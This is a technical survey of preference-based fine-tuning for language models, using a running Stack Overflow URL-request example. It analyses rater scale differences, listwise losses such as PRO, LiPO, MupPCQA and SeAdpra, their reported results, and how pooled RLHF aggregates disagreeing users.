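Yang and colleagues first fine-tune Code Llama, Meta's language model for programming, on accepted answers with more than 100 votes. This stage, which they call Preference Standardization, is meant to teach the model the subject and control the quality of its answers. None of the scores described above is part of it. In ALMupQA, the same stage is called foundational supervised fine-tuning.

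The asker's choice affects MupPCQA most clearly here, because acceptance decides which answers the model copies. The threshold of 100 compares raw totals across questions, which the conversions above are meant to avoid. It favours popular questions and answers that have had years to collect votes, so it probably favours older software too.

### Whether one user's 8 equals another's

Unlike Stack Overflow, some systems let users give an answer a numerical score, such as 8 out of 10. These scores need interpreting because raters use the scale differently. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) describe two ways in which raters differ. One rater may be lenient and give only scores from 0.6 to 1, while a strict one gives only scores from 0 to 0.4. Or one may be moderate and the other extreme, so that the first rater's 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to the second's 0.1 and 0.9.

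A common remedy is to use min–max scaling to put each person's ratings on the same range. Suppose two Python 3 users rate two answers. The first gives the `urllib.request` code 9 and the `requests` code 8 because they slightly dislike installing things. The second, whose employer forbids extra libraries, gives them 9 and 1. After scaling, both users' scores are 1 and 0, so the first user's mild preference counts as much as the second user's firm requirement.

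Rescaling everyone's ratings to the same range assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to everyone. It also assumes that everyone has seen a similar spread of answers, because if someone has rated only good answers, the least good of them still becomes 0. Leaving the ratings unchanged assumes instead that everyone uses the numbers in the same way. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which assumption is right, because a difference in how strongly people feel and a difference in how they use the numbers can produce the same ratings.

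Linear corrections, which shift and stretch each person's scale, fail when someone's scale is uneven, like that of the extreme rater above. They also need enough ratings from each person. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, who helped run the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012. His team tried adjusting for differences between paper reviewers and "generally found it significantly harmful".

Many researchers have concluded that only the ranking within each person's scores is useful. Wang and Shah prove that this gives up too much. Take two papers and two reviewers, and give each reviewer one paper at random. Neither reviewer has compared the papers, so a method based on rankings can only toss a coin. Always choosing the paper with the higher score is not guaranteed to do better, because the reviewers' scales may differ in any way that preserves order. Wang and Shah's method chooses the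 higher-scoring paper with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores, such as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{1+g}\right) \quad \text{for a gap of } g.$$

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the method is right 72% of the time. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, and the method is right 36% of the time. The average is 54%, compared with 50% for a coin toss or for always trusting the higher score. The method does better because the gap between the two scores is larger when the higher score belongs to the better paper.

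The gain is small, but Wang and Shah prove that it always exists, however the scales differ, provided that papers are assigned to reviewers at random. They have careful reviewers in mind and warn that people rushing through small online tasks may give scores that don't match their own rankings. Stack Overflow doesn't meet the condition of random assignment, because its readers choose what to read and vote on.

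### How much people's scales differ

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) measures these differences in PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers from 0 to 100. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences first scores each answer. Raj then fits a straight line relating each person's ratings to those scores. The line's offset is how high the person's ratings start, and its slope is how much they change with the score. A line fitted to only a few ratings is unreliable, so the method blends each person's line with the average line, giving the average more weight when the person's own line is less certain.

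For 1,394 people with at least six ratings each, a single line for everybody predicted ratings not used for fitting with a typical error of 25.5 points. The blended personal lines reduced the error by 8.6%, to 23.3 points. Personal offsets alone reduced it by 7.5% and personal slopes alone by 0.7%, so people on PRISM differed mostly in how generously they rated. An error of 23 points is still large on a 100-point scale, which suggests that most of what the reward model gets wrong has little to do with how people use the scale.

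The correction made predictions worse for 28% of people. At about three ratings per person it did worse than the common line, and Raj recommends waiting until a person has given at least five before using it. Many users of a programming site would never give five ratings.

The personal lines also left the reward model's pairwise accuracy unchanged at 68.3%. Raj proves that a line with a positive slope cannot change which of two answers scores higher, which is also why MupPCQA's bias and vote scores give one ordering. Rescaling can change how much each comparison counts in training, but it cannot make a reward model rank answers differently for different people.

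Forcing everyone onto the same slope would also be a mistake, because it would erase some real disagreement. Raj found that slopes on PRISM varied mostly because people valued different things, and much less because their ratings were noisy.

### Rating scales and disagreement in training

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how such choices affect a trained model. The study, presented at the AI conference AAAI, concerns offensive language, not programming. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About three people rated each response,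 and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

The team then used DPO to train seven language models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the toxicity ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. In a check on 50 responses, its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time.

| Version of the toxicity ratings | Average change in toxicity score |
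|---|---|
| Five-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average rating per response | −0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority rating per response | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one random rating per response | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

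The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22% more than the two-point scale. This suggests that the strength of an opinion is useful to a model, even though people may not mean the same thing by "strongly". But according to the paper's extended version (2025), the team made the shorter scales by merging categories in the five-point ratings. People who see only two options might answer differently, and dropping neutral ratings also left less data. The comparison therefore measures the loss from simplifying ratings after collecting them, but doesn't show which scale to offer people.

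Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than taking the majority rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but the datasets also differed in size. The full dataset had 5,475 toxicity ratings, compared with 1,761 when each response had only one. If raters disagreed about 85% of the responses, the dataset of unanimous ratings had only about 260, which may be enough to explain its poor result.

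The average, majority and random versions are easier to compare because each started with one rating per response. Averaging did much better than the other two and almost as well as keeping every rating. The majority version did little better than picking one rater, probably because five categories and about three raters often produce no majority, and the team broke ties at random. An average uses every rating and reduces the effect of one unusually harsh or lenient person. This matters because each participant saw only five randomly chosen responses, so comparing two responses to the same prompt usually meant comparing one person's "agree" with another's.

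The study also found that the odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. Men may have found the responses less toxic, or they may have used the scale more leniently. Either way, the difference affected what the models learned, since those trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

All of these results measure how much toxicity fell, according to one model judge. A larger fall means training moved the models further in a direction most people would approve of. It does not show that training on all the ratings served people in the minority any better, because the trained models still gave everyone the same answers.

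## Training on a ranked list of answers from several viewpoints

Making scores comparable doesn't determine which answer a model should learn to prefer when the scores conflict. ALMupQA and MupPCQA both rank the candidate answers to a question and train on the whole ranking. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents SeAdpra, a later method from the same university that does the same. The three methods use similar losses but combine the viewpoints in different ways.

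### What a list adds to a pair

List-based training usually turns each choice in the Plackett–Luce model into a round of training. Each round uses the highest-ranked remaining answer as the positive example and the others as negatives, then removes the positive from the list.

Suppose the running example's three answers are ranked by votes and the model gives them equal scores. In each round, the loss pushes the positive's score up by one minus its probability and pushes each negative's score down by that negative's probability. The first round pushes the Python 3 answer up by 0.67 and the other two down by 0.33 each. The second pushes the Python 2 answer up by 0.5 and the `requests` answer down by 0.5.

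| Candidate answer | Push from one pair (Python 3 over Python 2) | Push from all three pairs | Push from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python 3 answer | +0.5 | +1 | +0.67 |
| Python 2 answer | −0.5 | 0 | +0.17 |
| `requests` answer | 0 | −1 | −0.83 |

Training on the single pair teaches the model only to avoid the Python 2 answer, while training on the list also teaches it that the top-ranked answer is better than the `requests` answer. Training on all three pairs has much the same effect as training on the list, so most of the benefit comes from including every answer rather than from the choice of formula.

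Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, used this procedure in a method called PRO. PRO scores an answer by the average log probability of its tokens, without comparing it to the starting model. To keep the text fluent, PRO adds supervised fine-tuning on the top answer, with a weight of $0.05(K-1)^2$ for a list of $K$ answers. The weight is 0.2 for three answers and 3.2 for nine, so longer lists put more emphasis on imitating the top answer.

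Song and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on conversations with two ranked answers each, then repeated the training with a third answer written by another model. A separate reward model scored the results.

| Answers used in training | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Two original answers | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Third answer from Alpaca, a small open model | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| Third answer from ChatGPT | 64.1 | 68.0 |

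PRO's lead with two answers may come from the added fine-tuning. It cannot come from using lists, because a list of two answers is the same as a pair. Adding a third answer from ChatGPT improved both methods by more than 11 points, while the methods never differed by more than 4, so the quality of the answers in the list mattered more than the choice of loss.

Like any method that keeps only ranks, the list loss ignores the gaps between answers. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, therefore go back to pairs, in a method called LiPO-λ that gives each pair a weight:

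$$L = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{D_i}-\frac{1}{D_j}\right|.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is an answer's quality label, $s_i$ is its DPO score, $G_i = 2^{\psi_i}-1$, and $D_i$ is the logarithm of one plus the answer's position in the model's current ranking. A pair gets a large weight if the answers differ greatly in quality and swapping them would change the top of the ranking. For example, if the labels are the min–max vote scores and the model currently ranks the `requests` answer first and the Python 2 answer last, the pair of Python 3 and Python 2 answers gets about a tenth of the weight of either pair that includes the `requests` answer.

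In tests with eight answers per question, Liu and colleagues found that the list loss used in both PRO and the list version of DPO did no better than ordinary DPO trained on all the pairs, while LiPO-λ did better than both. The main reason to train on lists is therefore to use all the answers, and perhaps to weight the comparisons between them.

### ALMupQA: one ranking from a weighted sum

ALMupQA combines the viewpoints before training starts. It adds the bias, vote and content scores described earlier,

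$$r_i = \alpha_1 b_i + \alpha_2 u_i + \alpha_3 c_i,$$

and ranks the answers by the total. The table works this out with all three weights set to 1. The content scores are invented, but they favour the `requests` answer because the example model does too.

| Candidate answer | Bias score | Vote score | Content score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python 3 answer | −0.92 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Python 2 answer (accepted) | −1.42 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.64 |
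| `requests` answer | −3.25 | 0 | 3 | −0.25 |

The loss uses only the resulting order. If $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the answers from highest to lowest total and $f(y)$ is the model's score for an answer, then

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{f(y_i)}}{\sum_{k=i}^{K}e^{f(y_k)}} + \alpha L_{\text{SFT}}(y_1).$$

The first part is the list loss, and the second is supervised fine-tuning on the top answer. If the model starts with equal scores, the list loss pushes the Python 3 answer up by 0.67, the `requests` answer up by 0.17 and the Python 2 answer down by 0.83. The strongest push is against the Python 2 answer, which is the accepted answer that ALMupQA's first stage had trained the model to copy. The fine-tuning now trains the model to copy the Python 3 answer instead.

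A weighted sum is easy to understand, but it lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another, at a rate set by the weights. When a question has two answers with different vote totals, their bias scores always differ by 2 and their vote scores by 1. With equal weights, a lead of more than 3 in content score therefore outweighs any lead in votes, whether one vote or 700. The plotted content scores range widely enough that such a lead is quite possible.

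### MupPCQA: three rankings in one loss

MupPCQA keeps a separate ranking for each score, so different answers can be positives in the same round. With the scores above, the Python 3 answer comes first by bias and vote scores, and the `requests` answer comes first by content score. For each ranking $P$, with its answers in descending order of score $s$, round $i$ gives a probability

$$O_P(i) = \frac{\exp\big(s_i f(y_i)\big)}{\sum_{k=i}^{K}\exp\big(s_k f(y_k)\big)}.$$

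The method adds the three probabilities in each round, multiplies the sums across rounds and takes the negative logarithm:

$$L = -\log\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\big[O_{\text{bias}}(i)+O_{\text{vote}}(i)+O_{\text{content}}(i)\big] + \alpha L_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{top-voted}}).$$

Multiplying $f$ by an answer's score is presumably meant to make highly rated answers count for more. But when the score is negative, the loss falls as the model makes a positive answer less likely or a negative answer more likely. When the score is zero, changing the answer's likelihood doesn't change the loss.

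The next table shows the push from each vote-based ranking separately, with the model's output $f$ starting at zero for every answer. The last column applies PRO's way of including score sizes to the same bias scores.

| Candidate answer | Bias ranking in MupPCQA | Vote ranking in MupPCQA | Bias scores used as in PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python 3 answer | −0.61 | +0.67 | +1.55 |
| Python 2 answer (accepted) | −0.24 | +0.13 | +0.74 |
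| `requests` answer | +2.70 | 0 | −1.69 |

The bias ranking puts the `requests` answer last, yet the formula pushes that answer up strongly and pushes the other two down. The push is reversed for every answer whenever the asker accepts the answer with the most votes and the average vote total is above zero, because every bias score is then negative. A bias score is positive only if an answer has more votes than the accepted answer's total plus the average. The vote ranking has a milder problem. The least popular answer's score is always zero, so this part of the loss never teaches the model to avoid it.

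PRO avoids these problems by multiplying the model's outputs by the gaps between the answers' scores. In each round, it multiplies a negative example's output by how far that answer's score is below the positive's, and the positive's output by the largest of these gaps. The answers are in descending order of score, so the gaps are never negative. Song and colleagues found that multiplying by the gaps helped a great deal when they trained without the added fine-tuning, and a little when they included it.

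Another problem with adding the probabilities before taking the logarithm is that the loss weights each viewpoint by its share of the sum. Suppose that in the first round the model gives the top answer by content a probability of 0.8, and gives the top answer by bias and the top answer by vote 0.1 each in their own rankings. Content then gets 80% of the weight and the other two get 10% each. If each viewpoint had its own logarithm, the push on a positive with a score of 1 and a probability of 0.1 would be 0.9, but the sum reduces it to 0.09.

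MupPCQA has a full ranking from each viewpoint and is supposed to account for them all, but its loss lets a model do well by fitting one ranking, even if it fits the others poorly. Such a loss would make sense if each question came with one choice from an unknown viewpoint, since the model would only need to fit that choice.

The added fine-tuning does not have these problems, because it trains the model to copy the answer with the most votes, here the Python 3 answer, whatever the content score is. Yang and colleagues include this step to narrow the gap between the asker's choice, which the model learns to copy in the first stage, and the voters' choice. It may well account for much of the method's benefit. These criticisms apply to the formula as printed, and the code used in the experiments may compute the loss differently.

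### SeAdpra: multiplying the differences

SeAdpra compares answers by how similar they are in meaning to the question and by how popular they are, after reducing the votes of older answers. The ranking does not depend on which answer the asker accepted. Yang and colleagues use acceptance only as a filter, keeping questions that have an accepted answer.

For each attribute, SeAdpra fills a matrix with a difference for every pair of answers:

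$$\delta_{ij} = (G_i-G_j)(T_i-T_j), \qquad T_i = \frac{1}{\log(1+l_i)},$$

where $l_i$ is the answer's position when ranked by that attribute. The gain, $G_i$, is the logarithm of one plus the votes for popularity, and $2^{\varphi_i-1}$ for meaning, where $\varphi_i$ is the similarity between the answer's text and the question. The design adapts the same kind of pair weight that LiPO-λ uses. SeAdpra then multiplies the two matrices, apparently entry by entry.

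The table uses assumed similarities of 0.80 for the `requests` answer, 0.75 for the Python 3 answer and 0.70 for the Python 2 answer, and does not reduce the votes.

| Pair | Difference in meaning | Difference in popularity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python 3 and `requests` | 0.0109 | 0.879 | 0.0096 |
| Python 2 and `requests` | 0.0292 | 0.217 | 0.0063 |
| Python 3 and Python 2 | 0.0038 | 0.038 | 0.0001 |

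A product is large only if the answers differ in both respects. The Python 3 and Python 2 answers have fairly similar vote totals, so their product is almost zero, even though this is the pair the asker and the voters disagree on.

The differences are never negative and are the same in both directions, so they don't show which answer is better. To build a ranking, SeAdpra finds the pair with the largest product and picks whichever of the two answers is closer in meaning to the question. It then removes that answer from the matrix and repeats. Here it picks the `requests` answer first, then the Python 3 answer, leaving the Python 2 answer last. Popularity affects which pairs come up first but not which answer wins each pair, so the answer least similar in meaning to the question always comes last, even if it has the most votes.

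The loss resembles the list loss above, but its weights are outside the exponentials:

$$L = -\sum_{m=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{W_m e^{f(y_m)}}{W_m e^{f(y_m)}+\sum_{i\neq m} w_{mi}\,e^{f(y_i)}} + \alpha L_{\text{SFT}}(y_1).$$

As in PRO, $f$ is an answer's average log probability per token. $W_m$ is the largest difference in meaning between the positive answer and another answer, multiplied by the largest such difference in popularity. The $w_{mi}$ are the products of the two differences for each pair that includes the positive answer, sorted so that lower-ranked answers get larger weights.

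No weight is negative, so the weights cannot reverse a push the way MupPCQA's scores can. However, increasing $W_m$, the weight on the positive answer, weakens the training on that answer, whereas Yang and colleagues describe this weight as maximising its reward. $W_m$ is at least as large as any $w_{mi}$, so the formula treats the positive answer as if the model already favoured it. In the first round of the example, when the model's scores are equal, the weights raise the probability of the `requests` answer from 0.33 to 0.62, which reduces the push on it from 0.67 to 0.38.

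SeAdpra also keeps every answer in every round. The sorting gives the top answer a weight of zero after the first round, so later rounds don't push it down. But with four or more answers, the third round treats the second-ranked answer as a negative example compared with the third-ranked one, which partly works against the ranking.

The added fine-tuning copies the first answer in SeAdpra's ranking. In this example, that is the `requests` answer, with its 12 votes.

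### SeAdpra's results

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called StaCoCoQA, with almost 10 million entries from Stack Exchange, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on smaller selections from it. They measured the results with two new metrics, PrefHit and PrefRecall. Both begin by using a language model to find which candidate answers are most similar to the trained model's response. The general definitions are

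$$\text{PrefHit@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\Phi_n \in G_n(k)\big], \qquad \text{PrefRecall@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|\Psi_n(k)\cap G_n(k)|}{k}.$$

For test question $n$, $\Phi_n$ is the candidate answer most similar to the model's response, $\Psi_n(k)$ is the set of the $k$ most similar candidates, and $G_n(k)$ is the set of the top $k$ answers in a reference ranking. (The paper prints 2 in place of the final $k$, which fits $k=2$.) With $k=1$, PrefHit is the share of responses whose most similar candidate is the top-ranked answer.

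Suppose votes set the reference ranking in the running example, and a model responds with a guide to `requests`. The response most resembles the third-ranked answer, so PrefHit is 0. If the Python 3 answer is the next most similar, PrefRecall with $k=2$ is 0.5, because the response's two closest answers include one of the two top-ranked answers. With only three candidates, PrefRecall with $k=2$ can't go below 0.5.

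| Model | PrefHit | PrefRecall | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no further training | 0.203 | 0.803 | 0.093 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.243 | 0.813 | 0.174 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.250 | 0.813 | 0.173 |
| DPO on lists | 0.257 | 0.807 | 0.170 |
| PRO | 0.303 | 0.661 | 0.180 |
| RRHF | 0.330 | 0.823 | 0.226 |
| SeAdpra | 0.366 | 0.828 | 0.230 |
| Pythia 2.8B, no further training | 0.337 | 0.645 | 0.172 |
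| Qwen2 72B, no further training | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.690 |

SeAdpra has the highest PrefHit, but the test set seems to have been small. Yang and colleagues mention a test set of 276 items, and 13 of the 16 PrefHit figures in their main results are multiples of 1/276. If the test set had 276 questions, SeAdpra had 101 hits and RRHF had 91. Each figure would then have a standard error of about 0.03, so SeAdpra's lead of 0.036 over RRHF could easily be chance. PRO's figure is not a multiple of 1/276, which suggests that PRO was tested on different questions.

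The results also give little support to the paper's claim that lists work better than pairs. DPO on lists beat DPO on pairs by two questions. RRHF did much better than both, but its loss compares answers in pairs, as Liu and colleagues explain.

Pythia, a small general model with no training on this data, had a higher PrefHit than every method except SeAdpra, though its code is unlikely to have been the second best in the table. PrefHit records which candidate a response resembles most, not how close the resemblance is or whether the code works, so a wrong response can still count as a hit. Yang and colleagues checked the automatic similarity scores against human labels and found a correlation of 0.98, but this doesn't show whether similarity to the top answer is a good measure of quality.

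SeAdpra had a higher PrefHit than PRO on each of eight public Stack Exchange datasets, whose subjects range from cooking to computer security. The paper gives averages of 34.3% for SeAdpra and 32.6% for PRO, although SeAdpra's eight scores average 34.6%. Its lead ranged from 0.4 points on politics to 3.2 on cooking. This consistency is better evidence for SeAdpra than the Stack Overflow result, but the scores are low. The chemistry rankings are listed as having three answers each, so choosing at random would score about 33%, compared with 38.7% for SeAdpra and 36.3% for PRO.

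The paper also reports ablations, which are tests of the method with one part removed.

| Version of SeAdpra | PrefHit | PrefRecall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 34.8% | 82.5% | 17.4 |
| Without the list comparison | 32.6% | 82.3% | 16.4 |
| Without fine-tuning on the top answer | 30.4% | 83.0% | 12.6 |
| Without differences in meaning | 31.2% | 82.8% | 12.4 |
| Without differences in popularity | 29.4% | 82.2% | 16.6 |

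BLEU measures how many short runs of words a response shares with a reference text. Removing popularity reduced PrefHit the most, while removing meaning reduced BLEU the most. Removing the fine-tuning lowered PrefHit twice as much as removing the list comparison. Without the list comparison, SeAdpra is supervised fine-tuning on an answer chosen by meaning and popularity. This version reached a PrefHit of 32.6%, compared with 24.3% for the fine-tuning baseline in the main results. The two experiments may have used different settings, since the full method's score differed between them (it was 36.6% in the main results). Even so, much of SeAdpra's advantage probably comes from choosing a better answer to train on. If the test set again had 276 questions, the list comparison added about six hits.

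Yang and colleagues also tested SeAdpra on a safety dataset in which each question has two answers, labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. SeAdpra's response was closer to the preferred answer 56.6% of the time, compared with 55.6% for PRO and 54.5% for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers kept only questions on which both labels favoured the same answer, so this experiment doesn't test how SeAdpra handles conflicts between them.

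### Putting one viewpoint first

ALMupQA, MupPCQA and SeAdpra all mix their viewpoints. *SPA* (2025) instead ranks objectives by priority, so that a lower objective matters only once a higher one is satisfied and nobody has to choose weights. The language model evaluates its own answers for trustworthiness and helpfulness. SPA filters the answers on both, then trains the model on preferences that follow the order of priority. It uses no human labels. In tests on high-stakes topics, SPA made responses more helpful while keeping them safe, and it outperformed several other methods.

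In the running example, a priority rule could require that the code runs and then use votes to choose among the answers that pass. Enough votes could make up for failing code in ALMupQA's weighted sum, but not under this rule. The rule would still have to specify which version of Python the code must run on, and the order of priority is a judgement that some users might reject.

*SMPRO* (Swetha, Meng and colleagues, 2026) extends ranking-based training to questions about pictures, using rankings with several preferences and several groups of answers, without human labels. Its model scored 82.4% on MMBench and 81.9% on AI2D. Both are multiple-choice tests with one correct answer to each question, so the scores don't measure how well the method handles questions on which people prefer different answers.

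## What one model learns from users who disagree

ALMupQA, MupPCQA and SeAdpra have to construct a ranking for each question. Most preference training instead pools many people's comparisons and has to settle their disagreements to give each answer a single score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews research that treats training losses as hidden voting rules. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, has long covered voting rules and their faults.

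### Sixty users against forty

Suppose 100 programmers compare two answers about requesting a URL. Answer A uses `requests`, and answer B uses `urllib.request`, which needs no installation. Sixty of them find A more convenient and score it three points above B. The other forty have employers who forbid extra libraries, so they score B six points above A. Assume for now that a point means the same to everyone.

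Under the Bradley–Terry model, users who favour A by 3 points choose it with probability 0.953, and users who favour B by 6 points choose A with probability 0.002. The first line below gives A's share of all comparisons, and the second gives its average lead in points:

$$0.6 \times 0.953 + 0.4 \times 0.002 = 0.573,$$
$$0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 6 = -0.6.$$

A wins 57% of the comparisons, yet B's average score is 0.6 higher. A pooled reward model fits the 57% by scoring A 0.29 above B. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often and $\beta$ was 0.1, RLHF would make it give A about 95% of the time, whereas training towards the average score would make it give B more than 99% of the time.

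The model doesn't learn the average because a comparison records which answer someone chose, not how strongly they preferred it. People with stronger preferences choose more consistently, but the difference soon becomes too small to matter. An answer three points ahead already wins 95% of comparisons, and one six points ahead wins 99.8%. If the forty users favoured B by 60 points instead of 6, A's share would fall only from 57.25% to 57.15%.

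*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar example in which 70% of users favour an option by one point, and pooled training picks it however strongly the other 30% oppose it. The paper also shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, pooled training weights each user by the variance of their choices, so the surest users count least. This variance is 0.045 for users who pick A 95% of the time and about 0.002 for users who pick B 99.8% of the time.

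Many repeated choices by the same person would reveal how strongly they feel, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. But most people make only a few comparisons, and pooled records don't show which ones came from the same person.

### The argument for the average score

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue that a single model should aim for the average of users' scores, and they work out what is needed to learn that average. They assume that users belong to types that score answers differently, and that everyone chooses between answers by a formula like Bradley–Terry. They also assume that one model has to serve everybody, perhaps because it can't tell which type is asking, or because a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

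Since only differences between scores affect choices, a rule for combining the types should rank the answers the same way even if all of one type's scores rise by ten points. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' scores does this.

The table compares the average with a rule that picks the answer whose lowest group score is highest. At first, the sixty users give A 3 points and B 0, and the forty give A 0 and B 6.

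| Change to the scores | Lowest score for A | Lowest score for B | Answer with the higher minimum | Answer with the higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | tie | B, by 0.6 |
| Add 10 to all scores from the sixty | 0 | 6 | B | B, by 0.6 |
| Add 10 to all scores from the forty | 3 | 0 | A | B, by 0.6 |

A weighted sum still requires choosing a weight for each person. Equal weights produce the average, and Shirali and colleagues say that any other choice would need a strong justification.

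Ordinary training misses this target because it relies on the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big] \approx \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u]\big),$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the difference between two answers' scores for type $u$, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over users. The left side is the share of comparisons that an answer wins. In the example, the left side is 0.57 and the right side is 0.35. The two are close when users nearly agree, or when all the differences are small enough for the curve $\sigma$ to be almost straight.

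Collecting more anonymous comparisons doesn't help. A would also win 57% of them if everyone favoured it by 0.29 points, and in that case the average would favour A. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can learn the average ordering without some information about who made the comparisons.

### What information about users repairs

Knowing that two comparisons came from the same person is enough for an improvement. If everyone in the example compared A and B twice, 54% would pick A both times. If they all favoured A by only 0.29 points, 33% would. Shirali and colleagues train an extra model to predict such joint choices. It can learn from two different comparisons by one person, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. They then use it to estimate how much score differences vary between users, and add this variance to the DPO formula:

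$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\text{Var}_u(\Delta_u),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference and $\sigma''$ measures how the curve bends. Applied to the example, the correction replaces A's lead of 0.29 with a lead of about 1.3 for B. This is the right order, although the gap is twice as large as it should be.

With a label from every user type on every comparison, a model can learn the average exactly, given enough data. The method uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. Under Bradley–Terry,

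$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u},$$

so unanimous choices reveal the sum of the differences, and therefore their average. The cost is in data. Suppose five people represent the users in the example, three favouring A by 3 points and two favouring B by 6. The sum is −3, so unanimous choices favour B by about 20 to 1, but the five would agree only about once in 9,000 comparisons.

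Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the language model directly, as DPO does, cannot avoid this waste. With more than three user types, any loss function for such a method that is guaranteed to reach the right model with enough data must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. A developer can instead train a reward model for each type, average their scores, and use the averages to relabel the data for DPO. This uses every comparison, but the developer must know the types and train and store a reward model for each.

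### Tests with simulated users

To test this on a language model, Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on a public set of conversations. They replaced the human labels with choices by three simulated user types, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. In the anonymous version of the data, each label came from a randomly chosen type. The table shows how often the trained models ranked two answers in the same order as the average score.

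| Method | Anonymous labels | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Ordinary reward learning was usually right, so pooling doesn't always go as badly as in the sixty-forty example. Unanimous labels improved both methods by 4.3 points, but DPO did 22 points worse than the reward model on anonymous labels, so disagreement between users probably doesn't cause most of DPO's errors. The test also left out the main drawback of the unanimous method, because Shirali and colleagues resampled the simulated users' choices until all three types agreed, which nobody could do with real people.

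In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of group size. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, varied the ratio between the groups and trained one reward model on the mixture.

| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
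| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the harm to the smaller group had already happened when the imbalance reached two to one. Increasing it further made little difference to the larger group, since the reward model already matched that group's preferences.

A smaller simulation gives weaker evidence. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, generated 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical responses. A single reward model for all raters predicted 46.9% of choices correctly. Sorting the raters into three clusters and training a separate reward model on each raised accuracy to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

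Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the first result to a majority dominating the minorities, but each of their groups had 20 raters, so there was no majority. Averaging alone also cannot explain the pooled model's accuracy of 46.9%. Always predicting the more common choice would be right at least half the time, so the model must have failed to learn even that. The model was a logistic regression on numerical summaries of the text, and the researchers tested it on only the held-out quarter of the raters, who would have made about 240 comparisons. They did not train a language model on the resulting scores.

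### Pooled training and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count. In an election, a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks a rival below them, and the Borda count is the total. For answers, it amounts to the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference.

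This follows from how the Bradley–Terry model fits data. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If the data cover all pairs equally, then for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so the answer with the larger share of actual wins must have the higher score.

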